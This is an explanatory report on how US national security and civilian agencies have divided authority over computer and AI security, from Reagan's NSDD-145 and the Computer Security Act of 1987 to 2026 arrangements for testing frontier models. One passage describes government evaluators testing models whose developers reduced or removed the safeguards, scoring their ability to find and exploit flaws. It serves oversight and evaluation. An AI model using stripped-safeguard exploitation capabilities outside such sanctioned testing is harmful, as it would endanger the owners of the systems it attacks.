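# National security agencies and authority over civilian AI systems: the record from NSDD-145 to 2026

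## The agencies and legal instruments involved

Private companies design and sell most of the computers, networks and artificial intelligence (AI) models used in the United States, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies rely on many of the same products. When a technology that civilians build and use affects national security, the government must decide which agency sets its rules and tests it. Intelligence agencies know the most about how adversaries break into systems, but civilian agencies do more of their work in the open, where companies and the public can see and contest their rules. Presidents and Congresses have made different choices since the 1980s, and officials still disagree. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the security of advanced AI. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the Center for Strategic and International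 Studies, a Washington think tank, interprets the order's text as reflecting a struggle inside the administration over which agencies would lead, and warns that the struggle could undermine the order in practice.

### The agencies

Most of the argument concerns the National Security Agency (NSA). It is part of both the Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, and the intelligence community, the group of agencies that gather and analyse foreign intelligence. The NSA has two missions: signals intelligence, which is intercepting foreign communications and working out what they contain, and protecting sensitive American systems against foreign governments that try to do the same.

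Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, then the nominee for NSA director, described the director's current role in his written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*. The director runs signals intelligence under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence and a Defense Department under secretary. The director also protects the defence industrial base (the companies that supply the military) and "national security systems", the federal systems that handle intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. The same officer commands US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks. Rudd favoured keeping the two posts together, but acknowledged that separate leaders could each concentrate on a narrower job.

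The NSA's two missions, interception and protection, rest on different law. *Square Legal Pegs in Round Cyber Holes*, written in 2010 by an NSA lawyer, Greer, traces interception to Executive Order 12333, under which the agency may collect signals only for foreign intelligence, counterintelligence or the support of military operations. It traces much of the protective work to a 1990 presidential directive. The missions had separate staffs, budgets and oversight rules. The NSA could monitor a network for defensive purposes only after the owner or service provider formally asked. It could lend experts to any federal department if its general counsel approved each loan. But it had no authority to help private operators of critical infrastructure directly, and Greer worried about what would happen if the agency saw a massive foreign intrusion aimed at the banks. By the time of Rudd's nomination,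 the NSA was supporting internet and cybersecurity service providers, which Rudd said helped to extend protection across the country. It was also running an AI Security Center to counter threats to the AI systems of the military and its suppliers.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a civilian body in the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Companies mostly adopt its standards by choice. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. According to NIST's May 2026 statement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the Commerce Secretary had made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

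The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, oversees the security of civilian government networks. It can order other civilian agencies to secure their systems by issuing Binding Operational Directives. It has much less power over hospitals, banks and utilities, and mainly offers them advice, tools and services.

Several coordinators sit above these agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies and has not traditionally dealt with rules for commercial products. But in October 2026, Trump picked the director, Jay Clayton, to lead a new federal task force on AI. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Trump names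 national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...* (2026). None of those named comes from the Commerce Department. The National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. Starks (2026) reported in *National cyber director* that the current director, Sean Cairncross, warned against overregulation and called for closer collaboration with industry.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, also manages the drafting of executive orders. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a guide for members of Congress, describes how OMB circulates a draft to the agencies with a stake in it, which then argue over the wording, commonly through three or more drafts. Some drafts begin with an agency that wants a policy across the whole executive branch but has no power to bind other agencies. That agency needs the president's signature,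 and its rivals can object while OMB has the draft.

### One flaw, two uses

Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in Microsoft Windows that Microsoft does not know about. The interception side of the agency can use it to read files on a foreign ministry's computers until the flaw is fixed. American military suppliers, whom the protective side has a duty to defend, use the same version of Windows. If the NSA tells Microsoft, the company will send a patch to all its customers, and the NSA will lose its source because it cannot keep the patch from the foreign ministry. If the NSA says nothing, it keeps the source but risks someone else finding the flaw and using it against the suppliers.

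Criticism mounted after it emerged that the NSA had known of a flaw in Windows, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. The government decides whether to disclose such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies weigh defensive needs, commercial interests, relations with other countries, and the flaw's value to intelligence and law enforcement. When the White House released the charter for this process in 2017, its cybersecurity coordinator, Rob Joyce, stressed that agencies with protective missions take part, as do the State and Commerce Departments.

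*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) reports that the NSA itself wanted to disclose some flaws, rather than keep them secret, because they were so dangerous. Healey and Daniel also expect AI to uncover so many flaws that the government will have to change how it decides whether to disclose them.

There is a decent argument for keeping both missions in one agency. Greer called them two sides of the same coin, because people who know how foreign adversaries attack can build better defences, and people who know the defences understand the threat better. The NSA still lists combined defensive and offensive operations among the functions of its cybersecurity arm. But a company that takes security advice from the NSA, or gives it an AI model to test, cannot easily know which mission will use what the agency learns. The two uses are especially hard to separate when the model is good at finding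 flaws, because testing how well it can attack also demonstrates what an attacker could do with it.

### The legal instruments

An agency's authority is easier or harder to revoke depending on the kind of document that grants it. The table ranks five kinds, with the strongest and hardest to reverse at the top.

| Instrument | Force | Who can change it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Binds everyone it covers, including federal agencies | Congress, with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto | The text |
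| Executive order | Has the force of law if the president has authority to issue it | The sitting president, alone; Congress, within limits | Usually the text |
| National security directive | Same as an executive order | Same as an executive order | Sometimes the text, sometimes nothing |
| Interagency memorandum | Commits the agencies that sign it | Those agencies, or the president | Varies; agencies need not publish it |
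| Voluntary agreement | Lasts while both sides wish to continue | Either side can withdraw, subject to its terms | Often only a summary |

An executive order must rest on power granted by the Constitution or by Congress. When someone challenges an order, Richards explains, judges often use the framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a 1952 Supreme Court case. The president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has legislated against it. A statute therefore usually overrides a conflicting order. The exception is an order based on a power that the Constitution gives to the president alone, such as recognising foreign governments, so presidents have an incentive to describe national security matters as falling under such powers.

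A president can easily reverse a predecessor's executive order. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice telling employees that they did not have to join a union. Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Obama revoked the younger Bush's order in 2009. Congress can also cancel an order that rests on powers it delegated, but the president can veto the bill, and Richards cites an estimate that Congress has modified fewer than 4 per cent of orders. Denying funds is easier. Congress has repeatedly used spending laws to bar funding for a personnel office that Franklin Roosevelt provided for by executive order in 1943. If Congress supports an order, it can write the terms into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia, and later presidents must then follow the statute's procedure to end them.

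National security directives go by various names, and most presidents since the Cold War have chosen a new one. NSDD-145, with which President Reagan extended the NSA's role in 1984, is an example. A directive carries no less weight than an executive order. *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that only the substance of a president's decision matters, regardless of the document's title, and that a directive, like an order, stays in force under the next president until someone changes it.

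Executive orders and presidential directives differ in how much the public can see. Federal law requires the government to publish executive orders in the Federal Register, its official daily journal, unless they lack general legal effect or apply only to federal agencies and their staff. Richards quotes a legal scholar who says a president can avoid this requirement by calling the document something else. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, notes in *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025) that the requirement does not cover directives, which may be highly classified. EPIC complains that secrecy has held back public debate on cybersecurity in particular.

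An unpublished directive can also mislead people about the rules in force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Presidential Directives Mostly Withheld by White House* describes a case in which President Obama replaced a Bush directive on maritime security, publicly available on the Bush White House website, with one that he did not release. People in the shipping business could reasonably have continued to believe that the old policy applied. Presidents differ widely in how much they publish. By EPIC's count, Trump had published all but one of his second-term national security memoranda by late October 2025. He issued another, on AI, in June 2026. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to guard the most capable models, and the data centres that run them, against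 foreign adversaries.

Interagency memoranda and voluntary agreements are weaker. Two agencies can agree in a memorandum to share staff or divide a task, but they cannot give each other powers that Congress or the president has withheld. A voluntary agreement with a company depends on the company's consent. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in May 2026, are voluntary. They built on earlier partnerships, whose terms CAISI and the companies had renegotiated to fit new instructions from the Commerce Secretary. Changing the terms required no vote or court ruling, which is useful in a fast-moving field but means the arrangement could also end quietly.

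### Classified information and testing before release

Classified information is information that officials keep secret in the interest of national defence or foreign policy, under criteria set by executive order or statute. To read it, a person needs a security clearance and a work-related reason. Anyone who discloses it without permission risks prosecution. Most employees of AI companies have no clearance, so if the government classifies a test and its pass mark, as it does under Executive Order 14409, most of the people who built a model cannot check how the government judged it. The government has sound reasons for the secrecy, since a published test of hacking skill would show developers what to train for and show adversaries which attacks the government fears most.

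When CAISI tests a model before its public release, the developer frequently provides a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and often add filters around them. If a model refuses to break into a computer, evaluators learn something about the safeguard from the refusal, but very little about what the model could do without it. With the safeguards reduced or removed, they can set the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a practice network, and score the results. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings.

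By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that developers had not yet released. The total does not show how many took place early enough for developers to act on the findings. A model without safeguards is more dangerous to hold than the product customers eventually get, so it matters who receives a copy and what they may do with it.

### Four powers

Disputes over whether an agency should "oversee" AI tend to run together four powers that different bodies can hold.

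An agency that sets standards decides what counts as secure or dangerous. NIST does this for much of civilian computing, usually in public. An agency also sets a standard when it fixes a secret threshold for an AI system's hacking ability.

The body that tests a product against a standard need not be the one that wrote the standard. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds separated the two jobs in an October 2026 letter, announced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They wanted NIST, including CAISSI, to speed up its work on standards. For testing, they looked to a wider group that included CAISSI, the Energy Department's national laboratories and qualified private testers.

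An agency gains access when a developer lets it use a model or gives it a copy. Every tester needs some access, but an agency may also want it for other reasons, such as using the model in its own operations. In August 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director had asked for extensive access. The agency was then taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. For an agency with two missions, the conditions on access matter as much as the access itself. A developer might agree to a month of testing but object strongly to the agency keeping the model afterwards for intelligence work.

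Blocking is the power to stop a company from releasing or selling a product. It is the most coercive of the four powers, and an agency can use the other three without it. Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rules out reading its provisions on frontier models (the most capable ones) as authority for a mandatory licence. The government can still block in narrower ways, by refusing to buy a product or by forbidding its export.

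## NSDD-145: a presidential directive extends the NSA's role

President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on 17 September 1984. It cancelled most of a 1977 arrangement under which President Carter had split the protection of telecommunications between the Defense and Commerce departments. The new directive put Defense in charge, added computers to the task, and gave much of the work to the director of the NSA.

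### Carter's split between Defense and Commerce

Officials in the 1970s worried that the Soviet Union was intercepting American telephone and data traffic. Eavesdroppers can pick up microwave signals through the air, so President Ford ordered agencies to move networks carrying classified information from microwave circuits to secure cable in areas with a confirmed threat. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), he also told a civilian body, the Office of Telecommunications Policy, to plan wider protection for private communications with help from the Defense Department and the NSA.

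Carter's directive, PD/NSC-24, followed on 16 November 1977. His science adviser, Frank Press, chaired the first meeting on how to carry it out, and the State Department's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Subcommittee Meeting* record his summary. The Secretary of Defense was to protect classified government information and unclassified government information related to national security. The Secretary of Commerce was to protect the remaining unclassified government information, and to deal with private companies and help them improve their own security and privacy. Press's group would settle any overlap case by case. Some overlap was inevitable because nobody had yet defined which unclassified information related to national security, and the group asked the two departments to define it together.

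The NSA dealt with companies under this arrangement. Its director told the meeting that 11 telecommunications carriers and 17 defence contractors had already received a classified briefing on the threat. But the briefings had reached only senior executives at the carriers, and the officials present agreed that classification had largely "stifled open and honest dialogue" with business. They did not decide who would pay for the protection.

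By 1982 the government also had policies on protecting unclassified information related to national security when it was sent over satellite circuits and other telecommunications systems. NSA's *NACSI No. 6002*, an instruction on communications security, cites these policies. Reagan's directive therefore widened an existing category of protected information.

### How the directive came about

Work on a replacement was under way by September 1983, the date of an early White House draft titled *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security*. A popular story credits *WarGames*, a 1983 film about a hacker, with prompting this work. In the journalist Fred Kaplan's account, retold in Zappone's *NSDD-145*, Reagan watched the film and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the government's most sensitive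 computers. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. The film may have sped up the work, but two earlier presidents had already issued orders about interception.

EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* quotes a memorandum by Clinton Brooks, a special assistant to the NSA director, who wrote that the NSA "engineered" the directive. According to Brooks, it made the director responsible for the security of "all U.S. information systems" and removed the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), as NIST was then called. The memorandum is good evidence that the NSA wanted the directive, but it is an unreliable account of the contents, because Reagan kept a role for the NBS and let the director examine only government systems.

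### The threat and the chain of command

In the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), Reagan began his case for the directive by noting that computers and telecommunications were merging. He said foreign nations were making extensive use of technology to intercept communications or break into these systems, and that terrorists and criminals could use it too. The targets might include government systems and those holding the private information of American citizens and businesses.

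The directive set different rules for two kinds of information. Agencies had to secure systems holding classified information by whatever means were necessary. For systems handling "sensitive, but unclassified, government or government-derived information", protection had to be in proportion to the threat and the potential damage. Information counted as sensitive if its loss "could adversely affect the national security interest", but the directive didn't list examples.

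A Systems Security Steering Group, chaired by the president's national security adviser, headed the new structure. Its members were the secretaries of State, Treasury and Defense, the attorney general, the budget director and the Director of Central Intelligence. The Secretary of Commerce, who had shared the lead under Carter, was not a member.

Below it, the interagency National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee (NTISSC) wrote the operating policies. An assistant secretary of defense chaired it, and the NSA supplied its permanent staff. Commerce had a seat here, but defence and intelligence agencies had 12 voting members and civilian agencies had 10, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987).

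The Secretary of Defense, as "executive agent", carried out the committee's policies. The NSA director, as "National Manager", did this work on the secretary's behalf and was also the Steering Group's executive secretary. He could examine government systems for weaknesses, run a centre to certify their security, and review other agencies' security budgets every year. He could also "review and approve all standards, techniques, systems and equipments" for telecommunications and computer security. But he could not monitor an agency's communications without telling its head, or examine its facilities without the head's approval.

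The NBS still issued computer security standards for federal agencies, but only those that the Steering Group approved. Since the National Manager could also approve "all standards", an NBS standard might need approval from both. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, complained in *Computer Security Research and Training Act of 1985, H.R. 2889* (1985) that Reagan had not divided responsibility between the Defense Department and the civilian agencies. A GAO lawyer later told Congress that statutes already gave distinct duties to civilian bodies such as the White House budget office, and that it was unclear what an agency should do if it received conflicting guidance.

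An undated White House draft shows that the structure could have favoured the NSA more.

| Subject | Undated draft | Signed directive |
|---|---|---|
| Systems to protect | "the Nation's" | "the government's" |
| Harm that makes unclassified information sensitive | Harm to the national interest or the rights of US persons | Harm to the national security interest |
| Who approves NBS computer security standards | The NSA director | The Steering Group |
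| Protection of certain private-sector information | A national responsibility | Offering assistance is a national responsibility |

The directive Reagan signed was narrower than the draft, but it added two tasks. The Steering Group had to identify categories of sensitive information outside the government and recommend how to protect them, and the NTISSC had to identify the systems that handled that information.

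### What the directive said about private companies

Once the NTISSC had found such a system, the government could do only what the owner would accept. Under the directive, the owner of a private system "shall be encouraged, advised, and, where appropriate, assisted" in adopting security measures that would serve national security. The government would ask companies for their views on how to carry out the policy. The standards legally bound only federal agencies, although Reagan wanted the NBS to write them so that industry could adopt them voluntarily. The directive set no penalty for companies that refused help and gave the NSA no right to enter their premises.

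The directive does not make clear which rule applies to private systems that hold government-derived information. The rule about encouragement covers "sensitive non-government information", while the earlier rule, that systems handling sensitive government-derived information "shall be protected", does not specify who must own the system. If a private company sold access to a database of engineering reports written by federal laboratories, an official could argue that the stricter rule applied, and the company could answer that the directive gave nobody the power to enforce it. Commercial databases of this type soon became the main subject of dispute.

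### The government's case

Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense who chaired the NTISSC, defended the directive before a House subcommittee in June 1985, with two officials from the NSA and its computer security centre. They argued that agencies were failing to coordinate their security, that federal data was at high risk and that the NSA had the experience to help.

There was good evidence that civilian computer security was weak. In 1985 GAO surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies and found every system vulnerable to abuse, fraud or destruction, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Only five systems had at least one physical, one technical and one administrative safeguard, and only two provided adequate training. Some agencies did not regularly change their passwords. GAO later reviewed nine new systems, each at a different civilian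 agency. None of the agencies had treated security as a system requirement, and eight had performed no risk analysis.

The foreign threat was also real. *U.S. Seeking to Limit Access of Soviets to Computer Data* (Schrage, 1986) reported that the head of a Soviet data exchange centre had indicated at a conference in Rome that Soviet researchers used networks in Canada, Europe and elsewhere to reach American databases. This access was legal. In October 1986 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that espionage, including the theft of technology and intrusions into electronic files, had caused a "staggering loss of sensitive information", and it called government security policies fragmented (quoted at length in *Making waves*, Physics Today, 1987).

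Raymond Kammer, deputy director of the NBS, the agency with the most to lose, testified that the NSA had technical skills his bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire. David Pronko, whose company sold encryption equipment to military and private customers, found the NSA's approach to communications security more methodical than that of the NBS. The NSA's director, Lieutenant General William Odom, warned that giving the NBS the same work would mean paying for two programmes, one for civilian agencies and one for the military. The directive had not yet caused a fight between the two agencies. Kammer called their cooperation satisfactory, and a colleague at the NBS testified that the directive had done little harm to the bureau's security work.

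This is a decent case for having the NSA help but a weaker one for having it lead, because much of the trouble in civilian agencies had little to do with foreign spies or cryptography. Richard Kusserow, inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, had his staff interview people convicted of computer crimes against the government. They were often insiders whose employers considered them good workers. Virtually all knew their agency had security measures, but most thought these were weak. Agencies could have fixed much of this with better supervision and training.

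Latham also responded to fears of military control by telling Congress that the Steering Group's members were all civilians of cabinet rank. That was true, but the Steering Group set overall policy, and offices in the Defense Department carried it out.

### Poindexter's definition of "sensitive"

On 29 October 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser and chairman of the Steering Group, issued NTISSP No. 2 under the directive, titled *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications* (Poindexter, 1986). It defined sensitive but unclassified information as any information that could harm national security "or other Federal Government interests" if disclosed, lost, misused, altered or destroyed. The other interests included, but were not limited to, economic, financial, industrial, agricultural, technological and law enforcement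 information, as well as personal and commercial information that citizens had given to the government.

Reagan's directive had covered only harm to national security. In 1985 GAO had called this a gap, since agencies hold plenty of information, such as medical files, that needs protection for other reasons. Poindexter's definition covered that information and more. Kammer called it "totally inclusionary" and said it covered any data that anyone would spend money on. Latham seemed to agree that it was broad. He said it included all medical records in government databases and all the tax agency's information on companies and individuals, and argued that a foreign power could use even agricultural statistics against the United States.

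Yet the policy gave the NSA a smaller role than the broad definition might suggest. Agency heads decided which of their information was sensitive and had to develop and pay for its protection. The National Manager would help them assess threats "when requested". Odom had told Congress in February 1986, eight months before the policy came out, that each department must decide for itself what was sensitive.

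Much of the confusion came from two meanings of "protect". An agency can protect a file by stopping intruders from reading or altering it, and still give a copy to any citizen who asks. It can also protect the file by refusing to release it. Latham said that "sensitive" was not a new level of classification and meant only that the information needed some protection. Writing in *Washington Hotline* from the American Library Association's Washington office, Henderson read the policy as authority to restrict the release of a broad range of government information. Her reading was natural, because Poindexter had listed "disclosure" among the harms without distinguishing lawful from unlawful disclosure. In February 1987 GAO noted that neither the directive nor the bill then before Congress provided a way to decide who might have legitimate access.

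### The mosaic argument

Officials wanted to guard facts that were harmless by themselves because, as Reagan wrote in the directive, unclassified information "often can reveal highly classified and other sensitive information when taken in aggregate". This became known as the mosaic argument. Suppose a contract notice names the company building a new radar, a conference paper by one of its engineers discusses a frequency band, and a shipping record shows equipment going to an air base. Each fact is public, but someone who combines them may learn what the radar does and where the air force will use it, which is secret.

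People had always been able to do this in a library, but databases reduced a search from months to seconds. Donald Weadon, a lawyer specialising in export controls, told Schrage that the ability to search and organise public facts could create information deserving control. The Pentagon took the same view in a paper of September 1984. It claimed that databases saved Soviet military industries years of research and millions of roubles, but the paper cited no evidence for the savings, according to Physics Today's *In rough waters. White House cancels controls on databases* (1987). The paper recommended screening candidate entries and either keeping sensitive government information out of public databases or restricting it to American and allied defence contractors.

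Jack Simpson, president of Mead Data Central, which ran the legal database Lexis and the news database Nexis, told Congress that no "magical transformation" occurs when someone types an unclassified document into a computer. This does not fully answer the mosaic argument, which concerns what a computer can do with thousands of documents rather than one. Simpson made a stronger point when he warned that restrictions could inhibit American research.

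The argument's main weakness is that it sets no limit on what should be removed. Almost any fact could be the missing piece for somebody, and officials cannot know which other pieces an adversary already has. Removing a report from a database also leaves the printed copy available. A foreign intelligence service can send someone to read it, while thousands of ordinary researchers lose a quick way to find it.

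### Visits to database companies and libraries

Officials were pressing for restrictions well before Poindexter's policy. In a March 1985 letter, the Defense Department (1985) backed a plan, led by the National Security Council, to deny the Soviet Union sensitive technical information sold through the National Technical Information Service (NTIS), the Commerce Department's outlet for government reports. In May 1986 Latham told Schrage that he was worried about what users were doing, "and not just the Soviets". "If that means putting a monitor on Nexis-type systems, then I'm for it," he said. The options included a program to detect searches for terms such as "phased-array radar" and a licence requirement for foreigners. *Export Control and the IEEE* (Conn, 1986) quotes a newspaper article reporting that the Air Force considered barring non-US citizens from unclassified databases, and that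 the IEEE, the engineers' professional society, strongly opposed the plan.

On 11 November 1986 Diane Fountaine, a Pentagon information systems official, spoke at the database industry's convention in New York. She said the question was not whether the government would protect information but "where will the controls be applied?" Simpson, who attended, recalled members asking how they could deny access to customers or police their systems. According to Physics Today, the speech was the first public hint of Poindexter's policy, which the White House had neither announced nor published.

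Goldberg (1987) reported in *The National Guards* that an Air Force team and officials from the CIA and the FBI had also approached Mead, Simpson's company. They asked for subscribers' names and asked what Mead might do if the government imposed restrictions. Goldberg gave no date, but the approach probably came between May 1986, when Mead's general counsel told Schrage he knew of no such inquiries, and the spring of 1987. After the approach, Mead purged its system of unclassified technical data supplied by the government and dropped the NTIS file.

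Goldberg's article is hostile to the Pentagon throughout and wrongly says that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger signed NSDD-145. But the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology confirmed its general point, noting that some federal officials had recently shown interest in restricting or monitoring the use of Lexis and Nexis.

The FBI also visited libraries. In September 1987 *The New York Times* reported that the FBI was asking librarians to report on foreign agents, and a House subcommittee held hearings on the visits on 20 June and 13 July 1988. The requests grew out of the same fear about open technical information, but they were part of the FBI's counterintelligence work. Neither Reagan's directive nor Poindexter's policy had required libraries to report on their readers, and the White House had withdrawn the policy six months before the story appeared.

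### Did the NSA gain control of private networks?

The title of Poindexter's policy limits it to "Federal Government Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems". The policy applied to executive agencies and associated "entities, including their contractors", so it reached some private companies through their work for the government. It gave the NSA no power over a bank's network or a commercial database with no government contract. Critics often describe the policy more broadly. EPIC, for example, states that it extended the NSA's authority over computer systems outside the government, which is mostly wrong as a description of the text. One Pentagon official described a narrower scope, saying that the policy affected only the department's own databases and communications links.

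The officials who went to Mead changed what it sold without having legal control over the company. They asked questions, and Mead, which could guess what might follow, removed lawful material. Latham insisted that the definition of "sensitive" was "just an advisory" and gave the Defense Department no right to enter private records. He was right about the law, but Mead might reasonably have given more weight to being questioned by the Air Force, the CIA and the FBI together.

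Two other cases involved the NSA directly. In 1985, citing the directive, it investigated a computer program that had counted more than a third of the votes in the 1984 elections, and learned in detail how the program worked. Representative Jack Brooks, who chaired the House Government Operations Committee, called this an "unprecedented and ill-advised expansion of the military's influence". Goldberg does not suggest that the agency interfered with a count, but the National Manager's explicit authority was to examine federal systems, not local election software.

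The other case concerned commercial satellites. In June 1985 Weinberger approved a policy requiring operators that carried unclassified government traffic to protect the control signals of any satellite launched after 1990. Latham called the policy voluntary, but an operator that refused could lose government contracts. The Pentagon alone was spending over a billion dollars a year on leasing commercial satellite channels. A study for the Pentagon had estimated that the protection would cost up to $3 million per satellite, plus $1 million a year to operate. Goldberg's conclusion that the NSA would learn enough to take over any satellite it liked is speculation. The pressure on the operators is much better documented. It came from the government's power as a customer, which would have existed without NSDD-145.

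Members of Congress also objected to how Reagan had made the policy. Representative Dan Glickman complained that officials could avoid public notice and congressional oversight by issuing what would ordinarily be a regulation as a national security directive. Kusserow, whose department ran some of the largest civilian systems, testified in October 1985 that he had not seen the directive and had no input into it. A former Treasury official who had worked on the review replied that it had lasted nearly a year and that all agencies were invited to the meetings. The White House withdrew Poindexter's policy in March 1987 while negotiating with Congress over the bill that became the Computer Security Act. NSDD-145 remained in place until a new directive replaced it in 1990.

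## The Computer Security Act of 1987: Congress moves civilian standards to Commerce

The Computer Security Act began as a training bill, H.R. 2889, which Representative Dan Glickman introduced on 27 June 1985, nine months after Reagan signed NSDD-145. It would have had the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) research computer security and write guidelines for training federal employees. Later that year the House Government Operations Committee greatly expanded the bill, making it a civilian alternative to Reagan's directive, with NBS in charge of security standards and an outside board to advise it. The committee's chairman, Jack Brooks, had written the 1965 law, known as the Brooks Act, under which NBS already developed computer standards for civilian agencies.

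### The NSA plays for time

The NSA wanted to stop the bill. In an internal CIA memorandum of 9 June 1986, *Update on Computer Security Legislation*, a congressional affairs official described the NSA's strategy as "one of delay in the hope that time will run out". The NSA was preparing a paper to persuade the Armed Services Committee to insist on its own review of the bill.

By then the House science committee had softened the bill. The revised text exempted intelligence systems and systems critical to military missions, allowed the Commerce Secretary to waive standards, and let agencies with stricter rules keep them. The CIA official thought these changes had made a further review less likely, because the bill now did less harm to the Defense Department's interests.

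The White House budget office (OMB) had asked the CIA not to seek an explicit exemption for its own computers, fearing that a bill more agreeable to the intelligence agencies would be harder for the administration to oppose outright. The CIA official recommended letting the NSA lead the opposition. The official also drafted a sentence for a Republican staff member to insert in the committee's report, to help the CIA argue later that one section of the bill did not apply to it.

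The bill reached the House floor at the end of the 1985–86 Congress, under a shortened procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. It fell short of that majority and died. The CIA memorandum doesn't prove that the NSA's delays caused the defeat, but the NSA had hoped for that result.

### The hearings of February 1987

Glickman introduced a new version, H.R. 145, on 6 January 1987. His case was now stronger because NTISSP No. 2, which Poindexter had issued ten weeks earlier, defined sensitive information very broadly.

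In September 1985, Donald Latham of the Defense Department assured Brooks's committee that NSDD-145 concerned only information affecting national security. Poindexter's policy later went well beyond that. Testifying for GAO on 25 February 1987, Socolar reminded the committee of this assurance and called the resulting military influence over civilian information "a degree of control that is worrisome" (*The Computer Security Act of 1987*, Socolar 1987).

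Socolar acknowledged that the Defense Department had staff and experience that NBS lacked, and warned that NBS would need much greater capability to carry out its duties under the bill. He also thought the bill did too little to stop officials from labelling too many systems sensitive. He suggested a clause stating that nothing in the bill changed what the public could obtain under the Freedom of Information Act. He also suggested that agencies announce plans to designate a system as sensitive, give their reasons and any planned restrictions, and invite comments. Congress adopted the clause but not the advance notice.

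Latham and the NSA's director, William Odom, testified to two House committees on 26 February, according to GovInfo's *Computer Security Act*, an index to the Congressional Record. They praised NBS's existing standards but objected that the bill would duplicate the NSA's work. Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of NBS, disagreed, testifying that the bill complemented the work of both agencies and would remove a potential conflict between the Commerce Department and the NSA director. Commerce had changed its position since 1985, when it opposed H.R. 2889 because it thought the Brooks Act already gave NBS enough authority.

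Banks had a more practical grievance. They protected electronic transfers of money with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which NBS had issued, and the NSA had announced that it would not recertify DES after 1988. Geoffrey Turner, a security manager at BankAmerica, told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that the announcement had slowed the development and use of encryption in finance. His colleague, who chaired the American Bankers Association's data security committee, supported the proposed advisory board because it would give companies a formal way to raise such problems with the government.

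Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the NSA had no public charter. He argued that if the agency gained statutory power to decide what was sensitive, citizens would have no way to overturn its decisions. John Richardson of the engineers' society IEEE supported the bill but complained that its definition of "sensitive" was also too broad. The definition was still too broad in the final wording.

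### Withdrawal and bargain

On 16 March 1987 Frank Carlucci, Poindexter's successor as national security adviser, rescinded NTISSP No. 2 after negotiating with the committees handling the bill. The science committee credited the rescission partly to the witnesses' opposition.

The withdrawal removed the broad definition but left NSDD-145 in force, including the NSA director's power to approve security standards. Carlucci or a later adviser could have issued a similar policy under the same directive. The administration had indicated it would address the committee's concern about the military's role, but the committee decided to legislate anyway.

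OMB's director, James Miller, promised in a letter of 12 May that the administration would support a bill that met its terms. NBS would use the NSA's technical guidelines where they suited civilian agencies, but would treat them as advice and could review them. Where they did not suit civilian agencies, the Commerce Secretary could issue different standards. The NSA would consult NBS about civilian needs when developing its guidelines. An agency that considered a Commerce standard contrary to the public interest, including national security, could ask the president to review it.

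Congress let the president disapprove or modify a standard, but he had to make the decision himself, promptly notify a committee in each chamber and publish a notice in the Federal Register. Under NSDD-145, a group of senior officials had approved NBS's security standards. Under the Act, no such group could overrule Commerce on the president's behalf, and the president could not do so secretly.

The science committee approved the bill on 20 May. On 9 June, Reagan's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1987) endorsed it in a single sentence. The House passed it on 22 June, the Senate followed on 21 December, and Reagan signed it on 8 January 1988.

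### What the Act required

The Act, Public Law 100-235, made the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) responsible for standards to protect sensitive information in federal computer systems. NBS would draft each standard and recommend how far it should be compulsory, and the Commerce Secretary would issue it and decide whether to make it binding. Agencies could adopt stricter rules. The secretary could waive a binding standard if it would harm an agency's mission or cost the agency far too much, but had to notify Congress and publish the waiver.

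The term "federal computer system" included computers owned by contractors and other organisations that processed information for the government to carry out a federal function. For example, a state's own computer came under the Act if the state used it to pay out federal benefits, but a bank's computer did not if the bank used it only for its customers' accounts.
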